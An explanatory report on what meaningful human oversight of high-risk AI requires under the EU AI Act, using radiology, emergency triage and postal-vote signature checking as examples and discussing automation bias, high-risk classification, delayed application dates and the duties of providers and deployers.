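# Human oversight requirements for high-risk AI in health and elections: what "meaningful" oversight has been taken to require

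## What is human oversight of AI, and why do laws require it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system in use. Lawmakers in many countries require it where AI mistakes can do serious harm, including in medicine and elections. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, 23 of which were laws or bills. "Oversight" covers several different jobs, and two invented cases help to tell them apart.

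A radiologist opens a chest scan. Software has drawn a box around a small shadow and estimated a 71% chance of cancer. She studies the scan, reads the patient's notes and writes her own report.

A clerk in a county election office is checking envelopes from postal voters. Software has compared the signature on one envelope with the one on the voter's registration form and marked it "mismatch". If the clerk confirms the mismatch, the voter gets a letter asking for proof of identity; otherwise, the ballot goes on to be counted.

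The radiologist makes the decision herself, using the software's finding as one input. The clerk approves or rejects a finished output. Others might monitor a system as it runs, with the power to stop it, or audit its results afterwards.

| Kind of oversight | In the hospital | In the election office | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding each case with AI advice | A radiologist reads the scan with the AI finding beside it | A clerk compares the signatures, with the software's score on the screen | There is no decision |
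| Approving or rejecting a finished output | A radiologist signs or sends back a report that software drafted | A clerk confirms or clears a "mismatch" mark | The output waits |
| Watching a running system, with power to stop it | A duty doctor watches software reorder the queue of scans | A supervisor watches software sort envelopes | The system carries on |
| Auditing results afterwards | A senior radiologist rechecks a sample of last month's reports | Staff recheck a sample of last week's signatures | Past results stand |

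The last column matters most for the usual vocabulary. A human in the loop must act before the system can produce any decision, while a human on the loop can correct or stop a system that otherwise runs without them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A small change of settings can turn one into the other. Suppose a "mismatch" mark now takes effect at midnight unless the clerk has cleared it. The clerk is now on the loop, and on days when he is too busy to review every mark, voters will get letters that nobody decided to send.

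Audits are harder to classify under this scheme. For Baum and Laux, the test is whether a person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes. Checking a whole batch of results before release is thus a slow form of live supervision, while checking it after release mostly improves the next batch. They also count limits that people set in advance, such as how different two signatures must look before the software flags them, as long as someone later revises those limits based on the results.

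Each position tends to fail in its own way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving every case as the strongest but slowest control, which turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades, and people who review only overall performance notice harm to individuals late.

Some of the confusion over terms comes from the history of the phrase "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three fields. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, people's responses help to train the system. Researchers still disagree about which jobs count as oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider software that looks for bleeding in head scans. They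 treat the radiologist or emergency doctor who uses the software as part of the task. The overseers are the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for a decline in the software's performance. Yet they also say that a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report is doing real-time oversight.

Baum and Laux use a stricter definition, under which someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgement is in the loop but is not an overseer. They accept that one person must sometimes both help make a decision and oversee it because nobody else is available, which is probably normal in a small clinic or a county office. But they worry that this person lacks the distance to check the decision, and they would add an independent check higher up. Since the laws on medicine and elections require all four jobs at various points, the broad sense of "oversight"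 is more useful for comparing them.

### False alarms, misses and automation bias

Software that sorts cases into two groups can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a false alarm, such as a box round harmless scar tissue or a "mismatch" mark on a genuine signature. A false negative is a miss, such as a tumour with no box or a forged signature that passes. Reducing one kind usually means accepting more of the other. For example, a program that finds more of the cancerous lesions in skin photographs will typically also label more of the benign ones as cancer (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, *Humans in the Loop*, 2023). Somebody has to choose the balance between needless biopsies and late diagnoses in the hospital, and between turning away lawful voters and counting forged ballots in the election office.

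A reviewer, the person who checks the software's output, may be able to see only one of the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. If election software sends a clerk only the ballot envelopes it has flagged, the clerk can accept genuine signatures that were flagged by mistake but won't see any forgeries the software let through. A radiologist has the whole scan and could catch a miss, but only by searching areas the software didn't flag.

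Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, including when it is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had documented it in aviation and elsewhere well before the current generation of AI. It is the only psychological bias that the European Union's AI Act names, and to Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, no earlier EU law had explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

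Laziness is only one possible reason that operators defer to an AI system. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, operators may also feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data, or fear the consequences of overruling a recommendation that later turns out to be right. Experts can be affected too. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

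Baum and Laux describe a slower effect, in which a doctor who works for a long time with an early-warning system in intensive care may come to see danger in the patterns the system picks out. Even when she overrules it, she is judging partly by what she has learned from it, so her check is less independent.

### Why require a person at all?

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person involved, and they complain that lawmakers rarely say which one they have in mind. They argue that nobody can tell whether adding a person has worked without knowing what the person is for. Four of these reasons matter most for medicine and elections, and each needs its own test.

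The simplest purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. Where somebody can later establish the truth, two rates measure how well a reviewer does this. The catch rate is the share of wrong machine outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Both are needed, because a clerk who cleared every "mismatch" mark would correct every false alarm but also accept every forgery that the software had found. Gaube and colleagues describe increasingly ambitious goals for oversight, from having a person take over when the system fails, to having the person spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them, to having the two together do better than either would alone.

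People can also weigh individual circumstances. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion is available if needed. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Similarly, the clerk may review a ballot from a voter whose handwriting changed after a stroke. The software is right that the signatures differ, but the ballot is still valid. Reviewers can account for such facts only if they learn of them and can change the result. A tally that scored the software only on whether the signatures differ would record the clerk's correct decision as a false override.

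With this kind of discretion, two clerks might treat voters with equally shaky signatures differently. According to Green, the public expects officials both to treat everyone alike and to respond to each person's situation, and there is no objective way to balance the two.

Accountability is a separate reason for human oversight. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) observe in *Better together?* that AI systems have no legal personality and so cannot bear liability. A doctor who reviews and confirms an AI diagnosis can answer for it. Crootof and colleagues consider this legitimate when the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Those four conditions, which don't include accuracy, are a fair test. Crootof and colleagues also describe how the arrangement can be abused by making someone a "liability sponge", M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for a person who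 takes the blame for an outcome without any real ability to affect it. A hospital could name the responsible doctor for every AI-assisted report and still be using doctors as liability sponges if they have only forty seconds to review each scan.

The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a decision made by a machine alone treats a person as an object, and a human decision-maker shows respect by being human. An attentive reviewer who never changed a result would satisfy this, as would one who made the results slightly worse. In the weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human decision-maker matters because of what they do, such as hearing the patient's or voter's side or giving reasons that someone can contest. Oversight must then give the people affected a hearing and an answer. This is harder to judge than it looks, because a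 person's involvement can make a decision seem more legitimate even when the reasons offered are not the real ones.

An arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail another. An election office might cut its errors by having a second clerk recheck every mark in bulk, without ever speaking to a voter. Some of the remaining reasons on the list are less admirable, such as protecting jobs and showing the public that someone has acted. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop now serve that last purpose.

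### Whom the AI Act holds responsible

The EU's AI Act, the first major law of its kind, sorts AI systems by risk. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the law bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, imposes transparency duties on a further group and leaves the rest unregulated. The Act permits high-risk systems only if they meet those requirements, which include human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

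Most of the duties fall on two roles, the provider and the deployer. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The company that sells the scan-reading software is a provider, and the hospital is a deployer. A public authority that commissioned its own software and ran it under its own name would be both. The radiologist is neither, because she is an employee whom the hospital assigns to oversee a system whose design she did not choose.

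The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This aim is closest to the error-catching reason. Corrêa and colleagues find that the Act also supports accountability and attention to individual circumstances, but conclude that it only partly puts these aims into practice.

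### A person present, and errors caught

A legislature can require a person to be present when an AI system is used, but it has much less control over whether that person catches the system's errors, and they may miss many of them.

Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for benefit fraud and sent questionnaires to online or postal mailboxes that many of them did not check. If they did not reply, it began to take their tax refunds and wages. No human was involved at any step in these cases, and Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93%. In other cases, which a human had reviewed, 44% of the fraud findings were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so comparing the error rates does not reliably show how much the reviewers helped. Even so, a review that leaves that many findings wrong is a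 poor safeguard. To settle the resulting class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

Formal authority to change an algorithm's result does not by itself make human oversight effective. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and its advisers had the power to change the result. According to the EDPS, heavy workloads, limited training and unclear guidance kept advisers from using that power well, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

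Green draws the harshest conclusion from such evidence, arguing that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies ask of them, so the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt flawed systems. That conclusion may not hold for every task. Corrêa and colleagues are aware of the same objections but think that, for a regulator, the extra safeguard still seems better than none. Green does not want to remove people from decisions, but proposes that agencies adopt an algorithm only if they first produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works.

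Such evidence is hard to get from ordinary records. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control while weakening actual control, and warns that a recorded review may prove little. Suppose the clerk confirms 400 "mismatch" marks in a row. The log would be the same whether he compared every pair of signatures and found the software right or stopped looking after the first fifty.

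To tell these apart, an inspector needs cases with a known right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that establishing one will be difficult, perhaps impossible, for many oversight decisions. A biopsy may eventually show whether the radiologist was right about the shadow, but the election office may never find out who signed the envelope.

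## Which health and election systems count as high-risk in the EU?

The AI Act requires providers to design for human oversight only if a system is high-risk. A system can qualify as high-risk under either of two provisions. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act.

Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for public comment on 19 May 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The European Partnership for Democracy, in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), expected the Commission to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December,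 so the examples in the draft could still change.

### AI in medical devices

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks that it meets EU rules. The radiologist's scan-reading software would normally meet both conditions, because it is itself a medical device and supports diagnosis. According to the law firm DLA Piper, most medical devices that contain AI are high-risk. But a device that its manufacturer may certify without an outside check is not high-risk under Article 6(1), however much AI it contains.

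*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the AI Act, narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or some other purpose unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health. A scanner feature that limits the radiation dose would therefore count, but one that rearranges the menus would not. The change makes little difference to software that is itself a medical device.

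### Health uses on the Annex III list

Three entries in Annex III concern health. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Point 5(d) covers systems that sort emergency calls, dispatch first responders or triage emergency patients.

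A health service cannot avoid point 5(a) by outsourcing its eligibility checks. The European Commission treats a company as acting for a public authority when the authority has delegated the work to it.

The list is exhaustive and does not mention diagnosis or treatment. AI for those purposes is normally high-risk only if it qualifies through the medical device route, so any change to how the Act treats devices could affect a large part of clinical AI. Much hospital software, such as a program that only books appointments, does not qualify through either route. A few systems qualify through both. If an emergency triage tool is also a medical device, its provider follows the assessment procedure in device law.

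Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission warns providers that a line in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude a high-risk use. For example, if a company's terms forbid using its general chatbot for triage but its sales demonstrations show the chatbot sorting emergency patients, the chatbot would still count as high-risk. If a general chatbot was not high-risk and a hospital uses it for emergency triage, the hospital can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

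### Persuading voters and counting votes

Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign.

The Commission's draft turns this into two conditions, which the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, sets out in its analysis. First, the provider must specifically intend the system to affect voters' choices or turnout. It is not enough that the system could have that effect. The system does not have to succeed, and it makes no difference whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group uses it. Second, people must be directly exposed to the output.

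The draft names three kinds of system that meet both conditions: AI that targets political advertising and optimises its delivery, chatbots that political actors use to persuade people to support a candidate or policy, and AI voter advice applications, which match a voter's answers to parties or candidates.

General recommender systems do not meet the intent condition, although the Commission accepts that they can influence political opinions by recommending political content alongside other content. General chatbots do not meet it either if they have sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts about how and where to vote. Without such a safeguard, a general chatbot could apparently fall within point 8(b), as a voter advice application does. The European Partnership for Democracy welcomes this but complains that the draft makes it hard to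 find and does not state it as a clear rule.

Several other systems fall outside point 8(b) because voters are not directly exposed to their output, including tools that analyse donor data, plan the work of campaign staff, generate campaign material or count ballots. Excluding tools that generate campaign material seems odd, since voters do end up reading it. Presumably the Commission's reasoning is that campaign staff receive the output first and decide what to publish. If so, a system can fall outside point 8(b) because a person decides what reaches voters, whether or not that person checks the output carefully.

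In its September 2026 response, the European Partnership for Democracy asked the Commission to expressly exclude two more kinds of system from the high-risk category: tools that detect cyberattacks on election infrastructure, and tools that maintain or verify lists of eligible voters. It argued that voter-list tools are administrative and not meant to influence how or whether people vote, but accepted that their errors could indirectly affect participation. It also wanted some systems added to the category, including voter-data analysis that feeds directly into targeted messages.

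The request on voter lists fits the wording of point 8(b), but it also shows how many of the systems used to run elections fall outside the election label. If the clerk's office were in the EU, its signature-matching software would probably be outside point 8(b) too, because it is meant to check identity and shows its score to the clerk, not the voter. Yet software that wrongly drops someone from the register may leave them unable to vote, a more serious harm than a poor suggestion from a voter advice application, which a voter can ignore.

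National election law may still require people to check such systems, but the AI Act's oversight duty would not apply to them through point 8(b). This gap comes mainly from the text of the Act, so better guidelines could do little to close it. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, subject to conditions, and must review the list every year.

### The Article 6(3) filter

Under the Article 6(3) filter, a provider may exempt a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk label if the system meets any one of four conditions. The filter does not cover systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so the maker of the scan-reading software cannot use it.

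The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts applications for publicly funded home care by the type of care requested would probably meet this condition, but software that ranks them by need would not, because it judges their content. The European Commission would even exclude a tool that labels some of the documents "less useful" for the official who reads them.

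A provider can also rely on the filter if the system improves the result of a completed human activity. For example, an official might write a decision and then use software to make its wording clearer or find contradictions in it. The filter doesn't apply if the software produces a materially different answer or changes somebody's rights or economic position, because that goes beyond improvement.

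The third condition covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them. For example, a health authority could use software to find completed eligibility checks that were inconsistent with earlier decisions on similar cases. Those findings may change a completed assessment only after "proper human review", which the Commission takes to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review.

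Finally, the system may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files or finding the legal provisions that apply to an application, but it must not evaluate the case itself. The Commission no longer regards the task as preparatory if the provider intends the software to recommend that the official approve or refuse the application.

A system that meets one condition is exempt even if some risk remains, because there is no separate test of whether it is dangerous. The provider makes the assessment itself. To limit abuse, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly and does not let providers split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. If one module extracts an applicant's medical history, a second scores it and a third drafts a refusal, the three count as one system. The provider must document its assessment and show it to regulators if they ask. It must also register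 the exempt system in an EU database, although the 2026 regulation reduced the information required.

The filter cannot exempt a system from high-risk status if the system profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, preferences or behaviour. Grouping people by age or sex need not count as profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from the grouping.

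This exception probably matters more for health and elections than the four conditions do. A system that sets someone's health insurance premium will usually evaluate that person's health. A voter advice application evaluates political preferences, at least if it handles answers that can be linked to a person. The provider of such a system could not use the filter even if the system's task were narrow or preparatory.

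### Why adding a person does not remove the label

An insurer's software that proposes a premium for each applicant is high-risk even if an underwriter approves every premium. According to the European Commission, classification under Article 6(2) depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and human review does not change that purpose.

Letting providers remove the high-risk label just by promising a human reviewer would undermine the Act, because they could then avoid the duty to make oversight effective by offering oversight of any quality.

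Human involvement can still be relevant evidence for the filter, which depends on how little the software does. If officials assess every application from scratch and the software only files the documents, this division of work helps to show that the software's task is procedural. An attentive underwriter who often changes the proposed premium may be a good safeguard, but the software is still pricing health insurance.

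The table applies the rules to some typical systems. The election entries follow the draft guidelines, except for the last two, which the draft does not appear to settle explicitly.

| System | Relevant provision | High-risk? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan-reading software that needs an outside assessment | Article 6(1) | Yes | It is a medical device |
| AI medical device that its maker may certify alone | Article 6(1) | Not by this route | No third-party assessment |
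| Software that assesses who qualifies for public healthcare | Point 5(a) | Yes | Listed use |
| Software that only files those applications by type | Point 5(a) and the filter | No, if there is no profiling | Narrow procedural task |
| Software that prices individual health insurance | Point 5(c) | Yes | Listed use, even if an underwriter approves each price |
| Emergency triage software | Point 5(d) | Yes | Listed use |
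| AI targeting of political advertisements | Point 8(b) | Yes | Meant to influence voters, who see the result |
| Chatbot that promotes a candidate | Point 8(b) | Yes | Meant to influence voters, who talk to it |
| AI voter advice application | Point 8(b) | Yes | Recommends parties or candidates to voters |
| Chatbot that gives only neutral voting information | Point 8(b) | No | No intent to influence |
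| General recommender system | Point 8(b) | No | Influence is incidental |
| Ballot-counting software | Point 8(b) | No | Voters are not directly exposed to the output |
| Software that maintains voter lists | Point 8(b) | Probably not | Administrative purpose |
| Signature-matching software for postal votes | Point 8(b) | Probably not | Checks identity, and staff see the output |

### When the rules start to apply

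Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for AI in products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules were due to start. The European Parliament's research service says lawmakers adopted the regulation on 29 May 2026, but the regulation is dated 8 July and cites a Council decision of 29 June.

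The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and the national bodies that will apply the rules were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so providers still had no official standard for human oversight.

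Many systems will have to comply even later, because the Act has a grace period for products already on the market. It covers a whole type and model, not just the copies already sold. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a scan-reading program in June 2028, it can keep selling the program after August without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Frequent updates could end that protection soon. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

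### The pending change to medical device law

The date for medical devices may matter less than where the Act lists them. Annex I, which names the product laws relevant to Article 6(1), has two sections. AI in Section A products must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI in Section B products, and Article 14 on human oversight is not one of them.

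Medical devices are currently in Section A. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to Section B as part of a wider revision of the EU's regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains that AI devices would remain within the AI Act but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements.

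Lawmakers had the same argument while they negotiated the Digital Omnibus. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign group's appeal to members of the European Parliament, warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argued on the industry's side that a separate process for the AI in a device would duplicate existing checks, and that manufacturers would still have to meet the human oversight requirements through device law. The Council wanted to keep both sets of rules, and its position prevailed, as MedTech Europe acknowledged. The final regulation moved only machinery to Section B.

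Health Action International is right that, under the Act's wording, Article 14 would stop applying directly to devices if they were in Section B. Whether patients would lose protection depends on what device law requires instead. To avoid such a gap for machinery, the European Parliament and Council ordered the Commission to write the Act's main requirements, including Article 14, into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

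The device proposal may not contain an equally firm instruction. The Petrie-Flom Center describes a power to adopt specific rules in future, which the Commission might or might not use. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes something closer to a task, in which the Commission updates the requirements for devices to take account of the AI Act. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, reads the proposal as keeping AI-specific requirements for human oversight. MedTech Europe's reassurance would be much stronger if the final text required the Commission to act by a deadline.

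The AI Act could also stop requiring hospitals to arrange oversight. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, but it does not apply to Section B products either. The provisions that the Commission must copy into machinery law include Article 14 but not Article 26. If lawmakers took the same approach to medical devices, a manufacturer would still have to build software that a radiologist can oversee, but the AI Act would no longer require the hospital to give the radiologist the training and authority to do so.

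The oversight duty may change even if devices stay in Section A. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit requirements that overlap with product law. It may limit Article 14, among other provisions, but only where product law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. It cannot use this power to limit the deployer's duties in Article 26.

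The revision is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. The European Parliament's health committee voted on its position on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing and inspection companies, criticised the committee's position for allowing exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent assessments. Its members have a commercial interest in those assessments, but reducing them would also affect which devices count as high-risk. Article 6(1) applies only to products that need a third-party assessment, so a device that no longer needed one would lose its high-risk label.

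## What does the EU AI Act's oversight duty require, and what does it leave unclear?

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it for human oversight, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to carry it out. Suppose a company sells software that gives each patient arriving at an emergency department an urgency level, from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can safely wait). In a public hospital, a triage nurse sees the suggested level next to the patient's symptoms and confirms or changes it. Emergency triage is listed in Annex III, so these duties will apply to this software from December 2027.

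### What the provider must build

In the European Commission's edition of the Act, Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. For the triage software, the nurse must at least see the suggested level before the patient goes to the waiting room, and be able to change it.

Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a crowded hospital might use the software to send home everyone at level 5, although the provider sells it only for ordering the queue. Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, so the provider can't use the nurse's oversight as an excuse for poor software.

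Article 14(3) makes the amount of oversight depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The triage company might program the software to withhold a triage level until someone has entered the patient's pulse and temperature. It might also tell the hospital to have a senior nurse recheck the waiting room every hour. Since the Act accepts "either one or both" types of measure, a provider could apparently leave all the oversight to the hospital, as long as it identified suitable measures.

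That would fit badly with the Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, high-risk systems should, as appropriate, include mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. Software that showed the nurse only a number would not give that help.

Article 14(4) lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

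| Provision | What overseers must be able to do | Example in triage |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The nurse knows that the software is less reliable for small children, and notices if it starts putting almost everyone at level 3 |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The nurse knows that he may be tempted to accept a level without examining the patient properly |
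| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The nurse knows that level 4 means "can wait", not "has nothing serious" |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The nurse can move a patient from level 4 to level 2, even after confirming level 4 |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Staff can switch the software off without losing the queue |

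The wording does not seem to require one person to have all five abilities. The nurse could override individual levels while a supervisor watched for anomalies and had the power to switch the software off.

Article 14(5) requires a second reviewer, but only for remote biometric identification, such as finding someone in a database by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. According to Recital 73, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log both confirmations.

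This rule does not require a second reviewer for triage or voter persuasion. Signature-matching software for postal votes probably doesn't need one either, because it compares one signature with one voter's record rather than searching a database for an unknown person.

### What the hospital must do

The provider's instructions for use connect its duties to the hospital's. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must describe the oversight measures and state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. If the provider knows that its software rates some elderly patients with serious infections too low because they have no fever, the hospital should be able to read this in the instructions and warn its nurses.

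The accuracy figure describes the software alone. Article 13 does not expressly require the provider to test the software with nurses and report how many of its errors they catch. A hospital could therefore learn how often the software is wrong without learning whether the planned oversight helps.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The nurse would need to know both triage and this particular software. He should also have authority in practice. The hospital would probably breach Article 26(2) if its managers discouraged changes to the software's levels, as some managers in Poland's employment service discouraged changes to its algorithm's results.

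"Support" is vaguer. It could reasonably include a colleague to consult and enough time to examine each patient, but Article 26 sets no minimum time or maximum workload. The article also leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

Other parts of Article 26 supply some of the evidence an inspector would need. The hospital must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and it must tell patients that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

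A public hospital must assess the likely impact on fundamental rights before it first uses the software. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment to describe how the deployer will carry out the oversight measures in the instructions and what it will do if the risks materialise. The hospital may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases.

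On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments, and it invites comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

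Article 27 leaves out much of the AI used in medicine and elections. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so a hospital does not have to assess diagnostic software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. The article probably does not cover political parties either, because they are neither public bodies nor providers of public services. A party that used a chatbot to persuade voters would have to assign competent overseers but probably would not have to describe their work to a regulator.

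### Must oversight work, or only be possible?

Article 14 can be read in two ways. The phrase "can be effectively overseen" and the word "enabled" may mean the company complies once it gives the nurse the right information and controls, whatever he does with them. But "effectively" may mean the oversight has to achieve something.

Laux and Ruschemeier defend the more demanding reading. They argue that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal test, and that the requirement would be meaningless if nobody had to check whether the provider's measures achieved their purpose. No court has settled the question, since the duty does not yet apply.

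They are probably right that a provider must do more than supply a button. If nurses in a realistic trial missed most of the software's dangerous errors, it would be strange to say that people could oversee it effectively. Yet Article 14 cannot plausibly require nurses to catch every error, because its aim is to "prevent or minimise" risk and the provider does not run the hospital. A sensible middle position is that the provider must show that trained people, working in the conditions its instructions describe, can find and correct the errors that matter most.

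Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that automation bias could be evidence that a provider or deployer failed in its duty. That goes too far if a single case is enough. Good measures may make the bias less common without eliminating it, so one nurse who trusted one wrong level proves little about the design.

### How much error is acceptable?

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. It gives no rule for weighing missed errors against false overrides.

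Suppose the software assesses 1,000 patients and gives 50 the wrong urgency level. The nurses correct 30 of those, a catch rate of 60%. They also wrongly change 38 of the 950 correct levels, a false override rate of 4%. This leaves 58 wrong levels instead of 50. If the nurses' mistakes all moved patients forward in the queue, the hospital might still be safer, because an unnecessary early examination usually does less harm than a missed heart attack. But other patients would wait longer, and Article 14 provides no formula for comparing the two harms.

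Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act does not name the opposite of automation bias, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. They suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep machines from taking over decisions. Providers might then encourage reviewers to overrule the system too often, to the detriment of the hospital and its patients.

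This is a real risk, but Article 14(2) gives reason to doubt that the Act favours overruling software for its own sake. It requires oversight to aim at reducing risks to health, and a nurse who wrongly lowers a patient's level can do as much harm as software that makes the same mistake.

Part of the answer may come from a separate standard on risk management. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft contains methods for determining whether a set of measures achieves "an acceptable level of risk". Such methods need not set a numerical threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that one approach can serve the whole Act. Product safety law compares measurable harm with a baseline of acceptable risk, while fundamental rights law requires an interference with someone's rights to be proportionate.

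### Is a warning about automation bias enough?

The easiest way for a provider to follow Article 14(4)(b) would be to add a paragraph to the manual telling nurses that people tend to trust computers too much. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as only a duty to notify users. They want courts to read it as requiring measures that make this excessive trust less likely.

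The Act's wording gives the paper's argument some support, because reviewers must "remain" aware of automation bias, and a warning that a nurse read during training two years ago may not achieve that. The paper borrows some ideas from attempts to reduce racial and gender bias in American courts, such as prompts in the working interface, a slower pace and records of past decisions. It also notes that the comparison is limited, since psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, not prejudice.

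The drafting history gives Laux and Ruschemeier less support. An earlier European Parliament opinion cited experiments on over-reliance and called for safe design and training "to overcome such automation bias", but the final recital contains no such passage. A court could conclude that lawmakers took the goal for granted, or that they chose a weaker duty. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the weak wording may reflect how little researchers yet know about the causes of automation bias and its remedies.

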